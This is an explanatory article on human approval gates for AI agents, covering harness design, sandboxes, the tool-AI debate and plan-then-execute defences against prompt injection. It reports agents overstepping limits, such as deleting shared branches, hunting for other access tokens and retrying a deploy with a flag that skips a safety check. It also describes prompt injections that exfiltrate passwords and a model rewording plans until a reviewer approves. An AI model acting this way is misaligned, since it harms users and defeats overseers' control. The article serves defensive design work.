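# Human approval between an AI agent's plan and its execution

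## What an approval gate is and where it can sit

An approval gate is a point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system has proposed a plan or an action and cannot proceed until someone approves it. Gates matter most for agents, which are AI models that repeatedly choose an action, carry it out through software tools and use the result to choose the next one. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, and other agents browse the web or deal with outside services on a user's behalf. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 had users approve or reject individual operations while the agent was running.

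### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model inside these agents, can only respond with text unless it has tools, according to *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent. Tools are ordinary programs that read files, edit them, run commands or search the web. If someone asks an LLM without tools how to tidy up a software project, it returns a list of steps, and the person decides whether to carry them out. An agent that gets the same request uses its tools to carry out the steps itself.

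In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes each step of the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software around the model runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

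The harness is the software around the model. The model never acts on the machine directly. It sends requests to the harness, which runs or refuses them, so a gate that reliably blocks an action has to be in the harness. Telling the model "ask me before you deploy" is weaker because it relies on a model reading the instruction and applying it. Anthropic warns in *Permission modes*, its reference page for Claude Code's approval settings, that a boundary the user states in conversation can be lost when the software condenses a long session to save space, and it recommends a fixed rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

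In a plan-then-execute design, the system writes a full plan before carrying it out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a version in which one agent breaks the task into subtasks and other agents carry them out. A chatbot's list of steps may look the same as such a plan, but it has no effect until a person acts on it. People have long disagreed about whether AI should stop at producing the list and leave the action to a person.

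### Three places for a gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a good running example from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the usual software for tracking versions of code, and it can exist on a programmer's own machine, on a server the team shares, or both. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

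According to Git-Mastery's beginner lesson *Deleting Branches from a Remote*, deleting a branch from the server hides it from everyone else but leaves any local copy alone. A colleague who still has a copy can put the branch back, but if nobody does, the work may be lost. Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible, which seems right as a default because nobody can tell from the server who kept a copy.

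A gate could sit before the plan runs. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source files until the user approves. The user can approve and let the agent get on with it, approve but review each edit, or send the plan back. One decision on a list of intended steps, made before any of them runs, is plan approval. For the branches, the user might see something like this:

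1. List the project's branches.
2. Identify the ones that are no longer in use.
3. Delete them.

Every line of the plan matches the request, but the plan doesn't show which branches the agent will pick or that it will look on the shared server. If the agent had listed the branches while still planning, it could have named them in the plan, and the user could have objected to specific ones. What the user can catch at the approval gate therefore depends largely on how much the agent looks up before it writes the plan.

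The gate could instead sit before a single action, such as a command, a purchase or an email. This is action approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user in the example would first see a harmless command that lists branches, and then, perhaps, this one:

`git branch -r | grep 2024 | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`

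The command deletes every branch on the shared server with "2024" in its name, and one keypress will now run it. It is far more exact than "delete them", and it shows the destination, "origin", which is git's customary name for the shared server. But it contains a pattern and no branch names, so a reviewer has to recognise "origin" and work out which branches match to know whether the command would delete a release that customers still use.

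The last place for a gate is after the agent has done the work but before the work takes effect. The work is kept separate from the real thing until a person accepts it. The standard example is a pull request on GitHub, the code-hosting service. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that enters a project's code only when someone merges it. GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) describes an agent that responds to a request for changes by opening a second pull request on top of the user's own. The user's pull request does not change until the user merges the agent's work. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals before a merge, the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it.

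A reviewer at this gate sees the finished work, including every changed line, and can test it. Deleting the branches would leave the reviewer nothing to review, because a pull request carries changes to files and deleting a branch on the server changes none. The user would hear nothing until the agent's closing message, after the branches were gone. A gate on the finished result protects only against harm that would not occur until the merge. To use one here, somebody would have to redesign the task, for instance by having the agent list proposed deletions for a person to run.

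A gate's position does not determine who or what does the approving. An automated reviewer is a second AI model that approves or refuses an agent's actions in place of a person. Some deployed systems now trust a model alone to judge whether an action is safe, although Wang and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that none did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans would start with an automated reviewer instead of a person at the action gate, and the company has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the same option for the merge gate in September. It is off by default, but an administrator can let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number.

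### How autonomy removes the decision point

Someone who follows a written plan by hand decides again at every step whether to go ahead, mostly without noticing. When they reach "delete the old branches", they look at the list, see a colleague's name in it, and ask before deleting anything. Nobody designed that check. It happens because a person is doing the work, and it is lost when an agent does the work instead.

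In a basic agent loop, each call the model requests runs without waiting for a person's approval. The output goes into the prompt, and the model requests the next call. The agent pauses only if the harness stops it or the model ends its turn with a question. Developers do not always want these questions. For example, Anthropic built auto mode to nudge the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification.

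Asking a person about every action would restore the lost decisions, but it would take a lot of their time. If a task takes 300 actions and each deserves ten seconds of thought, the reviewer spends 50 minutes on it, with interruptions too close together to do other work in between. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that the person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the alternative, but the arithmetic holds regardless. Reviewers also become less attentive as approval requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue.

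Wang and colleagues argue that no user can specify in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals come up during the work, the state of the outside world changes and the agent replans. Even in a small job such as fixing failing tests, which files the agent edits depends on test output that did not exist when the user made the request. Likewise, a user who approved the three-step plan for the branches approved deleting the branches on a list they had never seen.

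Developers decide how much human approval an agent needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, which they can choose separately from the agent's capability. For example, they can run the same model with an approval gate before every command or with no gate at all.

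### Rules and sandboxes

Most products fall between those extremes by sorting actions before a reviewer sees them. Huang and Zhou describe an approval gate that applies rules in order of precedence. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and the rest go to a person. Huang and Zhou would sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong.

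An allow-rule is a user setting that lets an agent run a class of actions without asking. The class can be narrow, such as the one command that runs a project's tests, or broad, such as any command that starts with "python". The broad rule permits nearly everything, because a Python script can do almost anything its user can do, including deleting branches. Anthropic's auto mode sets such broad rules aside for that reason. Bypass mode goes further and lets an agent run every action without asking, though in Claude Code, deny rules still block actions and a few especially destructive actions still bring up a prompt by default.

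A sandbox, by contrast, is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, whether or not anyone is paying attention. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. By default, Codex on a user's machine can edit files and run commands in the current project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. A command that deletes branches on a shared server has to use the network, so it would trigger an approval request under those defaults. If the user had already switched network access on, the sandbox would no longer block the command.

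### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

One of the four causes Anthropic distinguishes is overeager help, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to reach it but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching the machine's configuration files for other access tokens to use.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action affects. For example, it assumes that a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch is its own. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on the computing cluster, though that job could have belonged to another person.

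In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, file or message to redirect any agent that reads it. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to some web address "for validation". The agent may comply because it receives the user's request and the file's contents as text in the same prompt.

Last, a model might pursue a goal of its own, which is what researchers usually mean by a misaligned model. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

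Anthropic counts the branch deletion as overeager but also describes it as a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The harness can block the command whatever caused it, but the cause could matter a good deal to a person reviewing the plan. An agent that mistakenly believes the branches are abandoned will describe them that way in its plan, and the reviewer may accept the error. An injected instruction can arrive after the user has approved the plan. A model with its own goal would have a reason to word its requests so that people approve them.

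Tests of reviewers, human or automated, often use two rates. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a reviewer refuses. (Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and a false-positive rate, which is the wrongful refusal rate.) Both are needed because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, or a wrongful refusal rate of zero by approving everything. The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer with a catch rate of 90% and a wrongful refusal rate of 5% will refuse 9 dangerous requests and about 50 harmless ones. About 85% of those refusals are mistakes, and one dangerous request still goes through.

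## What a human approval can guarantee

A designer has to decide what an approval gate should stop before choosing where to put it. Stopping an agent from deleting the wrong files is a fairly modest goal. Stopping an agent that has picked up an attacker's instructions from a web page is harder, and the programmer Simon Willison considers this a separate, more worrying safety problem. It is harder still to stop a system that understands the reviewer better than the reviewer understands its plans.

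Long before coding agents existed, people disagreed about whether an AI much more intelligent than humans would be safe if it only proposed plans and left people to act on them. The claim that it would be safe is about as strong a claim as anyone could make for human approval, and the objections to it are a good guide to what an approval needs to protect anyone.

### Karnofsky's case for an AI that only reports

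The main statement of the claim is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give a highly intelligent AI goals that were good for people. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He called such software a tool, and software that acts on its own calculations an agent.

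His argument starts from the premise that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, includes a sketch of the program he had in mind. In simplified form:

```
for each possible action:
    predict what would happen
    score the result against the user's goal
report the best-scoring action
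```

All the planning happens above the last line. An agent would be the same program with "carry out" in place of "report".

Because planning and execution are separate steps, programmers can write a version of the program that reports a proposed action to the user. The report would describe the action, its likely effects along the way and the main alternatives. A user who dislikes the proposal can change the goal and run the program again.

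Karnofsky's next premise is that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, because its instructions are to calculate and display a score, not to bring something about in the world. The program could misunderstand the question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to disguise the error. He concluded that a highly intelligent tool would be far safer than a highly intelligent agent and still extraordinarily useful. People could even ask it how to build a safe agent.

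Separating planning from action is difficult because planning takes information, and collecting information is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the program would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, propose a way to get it. People could let it skip particular reviews once they had seen those steps work, which is close to what an allow-rule does now. The difficulty has grown since 2012, because a coding agent learns much of what it needs by acting, and reporting before every such step would be impractical.

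Tallinn raised a different problem, which was that anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Developers now build agents in roughly the way Tallinn described, with the harness as the master program. Karnofsky was right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, which is why a harness can require human approval between the two. But this also means that removing the approval step takes very little work, and the writer Gwern Branwen later argued that economic competition would lead people to remove it.

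### Yudkowsky's reply

Replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) argued that much of the difficulty lies in reporting a plan's consequences. No report can list them all, so the program has to select. To select well, it would have to model the reader, predict what the reader would believe after each possible explanation, and choose the explanation that brings those beliefs closest to the facts. Choosing words for their effect on a person is much closer to acting than to displaying a map.

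Some good plans are also impossible for their reader to check. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, ending in positions that the program has rated with its own formula. Or suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. In Yudkowsky's example, people cannot confirm for themselves even that the protein will fold into the promised shape. (Software now predicts many protein shapes well, but a reviewer who uses it is trusting a second program, and the right shape is still a long way from a cure.)

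Rewarding a system for plans that people can understand might go wrong. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the prediction is almost certain. The patient believes it and commits suicide. The answer scores well because it was clear, its prediction came true, and the disease is gone at no cost.

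Scoring the system on how good the outcome is would not obviously help, since it might then tell the patient something false that leads to whatever it counts as good. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English description that nobody had turned into a program whose behavior they could predict. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the proposal more exact. The program would print its plan using a fixed procedure with no goal of its own, and would answer questions about the plan's effect on anything the user named. People would look for destructive effects, adjust the program and try again until the plan seemed safe. Yudkowsky replied that when people ask about effects, they mean the effects they care about. For example, a plan might free up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. The program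 may not mention the loss if it has no information that people value music, and if it instead lists every changed file, the report will be too long for anyone to finish.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has solved this problem many times. Google Maps, for example, shows a route that people can judge, even though nobody could follow a dump of its calculations. But its designers knew in advance what drivers care about. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition to improve its film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a particular film.

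The main question seems to be whether the display is fixed or adapts to its reader. A fixed display may leave out what matters in a situation its designers did not foresee. An adaptive display can cover more, but the system then chooses what the reader will believe, so Karnofsky can no longer assume that it has no reason to trick anyone. Most agents built on language models have adaptive displays, because the model that chose the action usually also writes the explanation.

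Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what people gain, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, but that he hadn't "made too much progress on saying it precisely." *Task-directed AGI*, a later page on Arbital, a reference site for the field, is hardly more definite, noting that having an advanced agent check something with its user probably comes with standard problems of its own.

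### Armstrong's two objections

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) argues that the best plan for a large goal will be more like a series of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and that nobody can tell its overall effect by reading it. The reviewer therefore depends on a summary, which can omit the one drawback that matters or, in Armstrong's most extreme case, describe a plan to kill all humans as "cure all humans".

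People cannot fix this by comparing several summaries and picking the best, because they do not know what plan the summaries describe. They could train the system on toy problems or spot-check some of its summaries, but Armstrong did not think either would add much security. He judged the tool only slightly safer than an agent.

He conceded to Karnofsky that having people carry out a plan themselves gives some protection. If a plan said to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on, an agent could work its way down the list, but people would soon get suspicious and stop. The plan would fail, so a system that looks for plans that work would not propose it. People lose this protection if they approve the whole plan once and software does the rest. The protection also has a drawback, because the system will favor plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late.

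In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong added that the best plan may be to let the AI act. A planner should make good use of the user's resources, and the AI is the most capable of them. So for almost any goal, "turn me into an agent with that goal" is a strong candidate. A less explicit version could involve copying the AI's software into another system, or getting people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice. A commenter objected that a system instructed to do one finite task and stop would remain a tool. Armstrong answered that a system can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

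In everyday use, a coding agent may ask to add a broad allow-rule, and approving that one request removes the need for many later approvals. The request may be harmless and save a lot of time, but a reviewer who treats it like any other gives up much of their control over later actions without noticing. By default, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks agents from changing their own permission settings.

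### Four conditions for an approval to protect

None of these writers drew up a list of what an approval needs, but their arguments imply one:

1. The reviewer understands what will happen if they approve.
2. The report is accurate about everything the reviewer would care about, including what will happen if they refuse.
3. The software carries out what the reviewer approved and nothing else.
4. Refusal is a real option, meaning that it stops the action and the reviewer can afford it.

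The chess tree and the protein are failures of understanding, while the overwritten music, the "cure" that kills everyone and, less obviously, the cheap cure for the disease are failures of accuracy. In the last case, the prediction of death came true only because the patient believed it, and the report left out what would have happened otherwise. The harm there also comes from reading the report, so an approval step after the report would come too late. In Karnofsky's design people carried out the plan, so he could assume that the actions would match what had been approved. When a harness carries out the plan, somebody has to make sure that they match. He could also assume that users were free to discard a suggestion, as they are with a suggested route.

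When an agent proposes deleting every branch with "2024" in its name from a shared server, the user cannot understand the consequences without looking up the matching branches. If the agent describes those branches as unused, it is probably guessing from their names or dates.

Approving the command doesn't guarantee which branches it will delete, because it works that out when it runs. If the machine's copy of the branch list updates after the user has checked it, the same command will delete a different set. Refusing the command at least does little harm, since it only leaves the project untidy, but a refusal is effective only if the agent doesn't work around it. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

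A designer could fix most of this with ordinary programming. The harness could expand the pattern into a list of branch names, show who last worked on each branch and when, and delete only the branches on the approved list, skipping any that had changed since the approval. The user would still have to ask colleagues about some branches, but would know whom to ask.

Suppose a hospital director has to approve a plan beyond their expertise, such as making Yudkowsky's protein and giving it to patients. Anyone can easily check that the laboratory's order matches the approved DNA sequence by comparing the two letter by letter, but this doesn't show whether the protein works. The director cannot understand why it should work, and cannot tell from reading the report whether the report is accurate. The director can refuse, but with patients dying and no specific reason to object, they have no better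 basis for refusing than for approving.

More explanation would not help much, since the director cannot check that either. It would be better to ask for approval of a smaller step. The director cannot judge whether the protein cures cancer, but can judge a proposal to make a small amount and have independent scientists test it on cells in a dish. The result would provide evidence that does not come from the AI. This only works for plans that people can divide into harmless trials. Armstrong's worry about plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late applies to the rest.

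An approval can meet all four conditions and still harm someone else, because it reflects only what the reviewer wants. Karnofsky told Tallinn that his system would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning one, particularly one willing to let other people act as a check. A user who knows that a branch belongs to a colleague can approve deleting it anyway. If the gate should protect the colleague too, the colleague or someone neutral needs a say in the decision.

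### Why gates stop mistakes better than deception

Human approval is best suited to overeager help, one of the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic distinguishes. The agent has gone beyond what the user wants, and the user is the best judge of that. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside website. A user who sees that request needs no special expertise to know that the script is confidential. The agent is not hiding anything, so its account of the planned action is likely to be accurate, and rejecting the request does little harm.

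The approval has to cover the action itself. Anthropic examined cases where its automated reviewer had let a dangerous action through, and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People could easily make the same error about what a colleague has agreed to, or about how far their own earlier approval extends.

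Human approval works well against honest mistakes when the reviewer can see something the agent got wrong. Anthropic's log includes an agent that attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database, meaning one that a live service depends on. An engineer who saw the database's name in the request might recognize it. If the agent had written only "update the test database", the engineer would see only the agent's mistaken belief. The reviewer therefore needs some evidence the agent did not write, such as the real name of the target.

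An agent's mistakes are manageable because nothing selects them to get past the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one harmful plan in ten. (This figure is invented, but Anthropic has since run a controlled study as part of comparing ordinary users with its automated reviewer.) An agent that confuses a shared branch with its own does so for reasons unrelated to what this reviewer tends to miss, so the reviewer will stop about 90% of such plans.

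Suppose a system is trying to get a harmful plan approved. It can write 20 versions, predict which ones the reviewer would accept, and submit one of those. If each version independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now stops only about 12% of the harmful plans. The true effect would probably be smaller, because real versions would resemble each other and no system predicts people perfectly. Even without malicious intent or any ability to predict the reviewer, an agent that keeps rewording a refused request gets much the same advantage. A model whose developers train it on what people approve might get it too.

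Prompt injection falls somewhere in between. The attacker wants the action approved and may influence how the agent describes it, but usually knows little about the particular reviewer and cannot watch the reviewer's reaction. The action can also reveal the attack, since a command that sends stored passwords to an unknown address looks wrong however good the explanation is. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for this reason, and a person can get part of the benefit by reading the command before the explanation.

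A model with a goal of its own is the worst case for human approval, and the closest to the one Yudkowsky and Armstrong had in mind. The model may have more information about the task than the reviewer, it writes the report, and it can learn from earlier refusals. Nobody can then count on the reviewer's understanding or the report's accuracy. The harness can still run exactly what the reviewer approved and block what the reviewer refused, as long as the model cannot tamper with it. A designer who worries about this case should therefore use deny rules or a sandbox to block some actions regardless of approval, because the model can try to win approval for anything a reviewer is allowed to approve.

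### What an imperfect gate still adds

Karnofsky could accept nearly all of this and still defend the approval step. Even a check that often fails may be better than letting the agent act without one, because it adds some delay, leaves a record and gives someone a chance to refuse.

The delay can help even if the reviewer understands little of the plan. A user who doesn't know which branches matter can post the list to the team and wait a day, and a colleague who needs one of them will probably speak up. The delay helps little if nobody else looks at the list in that time, or if waiting is itself dangerous.

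A record lets people check the system's reports against what happened. The hospital director cannot assess a single forecast about a protein, but after 50 proposals someone can count how many forecasts came true. Karnofsky's proposal in the comments relied on such a record. People would examine a plan, carry it out by other means, repeat the process, and automate more only once the system had proved reliable. This should work well against mistakes, which tend to show up early and often, but less well against a system that reports accurately until a proposal matters enough to lie about. It also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

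The chance to refuse is also useful when the reviewer doesn't understand a plan, because they can reject any plan they can't follow. A reviewer who does this will turn down some excellent plans. But the system then has to find plans that the reviewer can follow, which rules out many harmful ones, including the crude ones that Armstrong agreed a human check would stop. This does not solve the problem Yudkowsky raised about rewarding plans that merely seem clear.

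Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Modern methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions, though he had earlier guessed that this would generally be possible. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. His doubts about transparency are a problem for any approval that relies on understanding the AI's reasoning. They are much less of a problem for the delay, the record and the chance to refuse, because the harness can provide those without anyone knowing how the model produced its plan.

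## Approving a whole plan before it runs

When a reviewer approves a whole plan, one decision replaces many later ones. This takes little of the reviewer's time, and it happens when changing course is easiest, because nothing has been done yet. But the reviewer is agreeing to a description of future work, so the approval is more meaningful if the plan is specific, the software has to follow it, and a changed plan comes back for a fresh decision. Designers have made quite different choices on all three points.

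### Drafting and editing the plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which the user and the agent plan together, which the paper calls co-planning. A lead model, the Orchestrator, first asks the user a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan, searching the web first if necessary. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it, since one agent browses, another writes code and another handles files. For a request to make a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer-use agents, the first step was for the browsing agent to find the papers, and the second was for the coding agent to put their details into a file. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or get a new plan. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan by pressing "Accept" or typing it.

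The team chose to present plans as lists of steps in ordinary language. A Python program could express almost anything, but many users would struggle to read it. On three of the four benchmarks they ran, the median plan had two steps. On one of those three, a typical successful run lasted just under two minutes, with agent events about five seconds apart, so two steps covered roughly twenty events. A user who accepts such a plan agrees to a goal and a rough method, while the browsing agent still chooses every click.

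Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium passes. Seven edited plans before execution, usually to add a personal preference. In the paper's example of a useful edit, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger plans to search Amazon, and the user changes the shop because they know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Five participants complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, so a plan can be too long to read comfortably and still not be specific.

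A user's knowledge can greatly improve the result. In a separate test on 162 research questions, a second model played a user who had notes on how to solve each question, and the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The test doesn't isolate the value of reviewing the plan, because the simulated user also helped during execution and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant built into a document editor. Users assign each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves, and the agent stops and waits when it reaches a user's step. In a lab study, 16 researchers used the system on open questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of 86 steps and reassigned 15. Most handed even the high-level steps to the agent, partly to see what it would do. Seven of them then used the system for a week and kept more steps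 for themselves, such as deep reading and decisions about strategy. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea, saying "I don't trust the agent" with something nobody had done before.

### When the plan meets a surprise

In the loosest designs, an approved plan is only text that the model can read and may depart from. The agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) is instructed to write its full plan at the start, including its intended tool calls, and to note what has to change, and why, whenever it learns something relevant. This leaves a useful record, but the agent revises the plan itself. Claude Code's plan mode is also fairly loose. Once the user approves a plan, the permission setting they choose determines when the harness stops the agent, regardless of the plan's wording.

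At the strict end, *Soteria* (2026) describes a software guard that tracks the agent's place in a plan and allows only the tool calls available at that point. In a worked example about a cancellation, the model tries to skip a check called "No-Flown" (presumably that the customer has not already taken the flight). The guard blocks the call and returns a list of available actions, and the model corrects itself. This enforcement requires a plan that a program can check. A program can't enforce "delete them" because it can't tell which deletions the plan allows.

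A binding plan also needs a way to handle surprises, such as a product that has sold out. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator reviews progress after every round, and if the plan no longer works, it makes a new one and asks the user to approve it. In a test on 53 browser puzzles with user approval switched off, the system replanned in 52.9% of tasks. With approval on, a user would have had to approve a new plan at least once in more than half of the tasks. The rate is probably lower for ordinary work, because in this test the agent kept trying until it solved the puzzle.

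Cocoa is less strict. If a user's edit means that later steps no longer make sense, the system replaces them, which happened 14 times in the lab study. This seems fine for a literature search, where a bad step wastes a few minutes and the user can inspect each result before going on. It would be a poor way to handle deletions or payments, because someone who edited one step and pressed "Run all" could set off new steps they had never read.

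Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after requesting a change to it, and three wanted changes to be easier to see. A designer could satisfy both groups by showing only the differences, and by asking for approval again only when the new plan would affect the outside world in a way the old one would not, such as by paying a different seller or deleting a file. Searching two websites in a different order wouldn't need new approval. But the harness can apply this rule only if the plan lists its outside effects.

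### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted

Security researchers also use plan-then-execute designs to defend against prompt injection. A prompt injection can redirect an ordinary agent because the agent reads the attacker's text while it is still choosing what to do. If the agent has to finish its plan before it reads any outside content, that content can't add a step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends planning "in a trusted state" and then keeping the plan fixed during execution.

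Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's messages from Dana and email the summary to Lee. Given only this request, the planner writes three steps: fetch Dana's messages, summarize them, and send the summary to Lee. One message contains an instruction to send the user's stored passwords to an unknown address. The instruction may well mislead the model that writes the summary, but the harness runs only the three planned steps, none of which opens the password file or sends anything to anyone but Lee.

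*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to the tool calls, even though the list of calls is fixed. In the example, the message could add a false statement to the summary that Dana has approved an invoice, and Lee would receive it through a step the user had approved. The pattern also doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request, such as in text pasted from a web page. Wang and colleagues describe how users can remove the protection themselves. If a user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, they authorize whatever an attacker has put in the file.

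*SPA* (2026) uses a small programming language for plans to limit how untrusted text can affect them. A separate, "quarantined" model reads the text and turns it into structured values, such as a date or an amount, while the planner never sees the text. Only one kind of step can affect the outside world, and each such step must state its purpose, which would also help a human reviewer. The language also has a loop, which runs the same steps once for every item in a collection. A plan to delete each branch in a list is fixed, but it could delete two branches or two hundred, depending on the list.

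Fixing an agent's plan before it runs keeps an attacker from adding steps, but it doesn't prevent harm from steps that were already there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. If the real agent does something harmful that the reference agent would not, the injection is to blame. An agent could pass this test while deleting a release that customers use, as long as the deletion was in the original plan, because the reference agent would delete it too. Having a person approve the plan gives someone a chance to notice that kind of mistake.

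### Plausible plans that do not work

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks. About half could edit the assistant's plan, and the others had to accept it as written. Within each half, some could check and correct every action, and the actions ran automatically for the rest. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and compared the final result with a correct one.

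The currency task shows how a bad plan can look complete. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first step was to log in, and its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with both trades detailed underneath. But the software turned each top-level step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, and those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two.

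In the table, each range covers the group that checked actions and the group that did not.

| Task | Plan score as drafted | Plan score after users could edit | Correct results, plan not editable | Correct results, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
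| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing helped with the currency plan, though roughly nine in ten people who could edit it still got the wrong result. It made all three of the good plans worse on average, and for the alarms it significantly reduced the share of correct results. Across all six tasks, editing had no significant effect on accuracy. People who checked actions but couldn't edit the plan did no better on the currency task than those who did neither. They could correct an action, but the plan was binding and nobody could add a step once execution had begun, so they couldn't fix the error in it.

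For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed this error, and only people who checked the agent's actions had a chance to fix it. More generally, 235 of the 717 runs that started from a top-scoring plan still went wrong, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

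He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit it, 80–89% trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. Trust was about as high for the other two flawed plans, but this is weaker evidence of misplaced trust because the credit card plan worked in most runs despite its flaw. Letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate on any task, and made it less accurate on the alarm task. The researchers suspect that people trusted the plans because of how they looked, with numbered steps that covered most of the request. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

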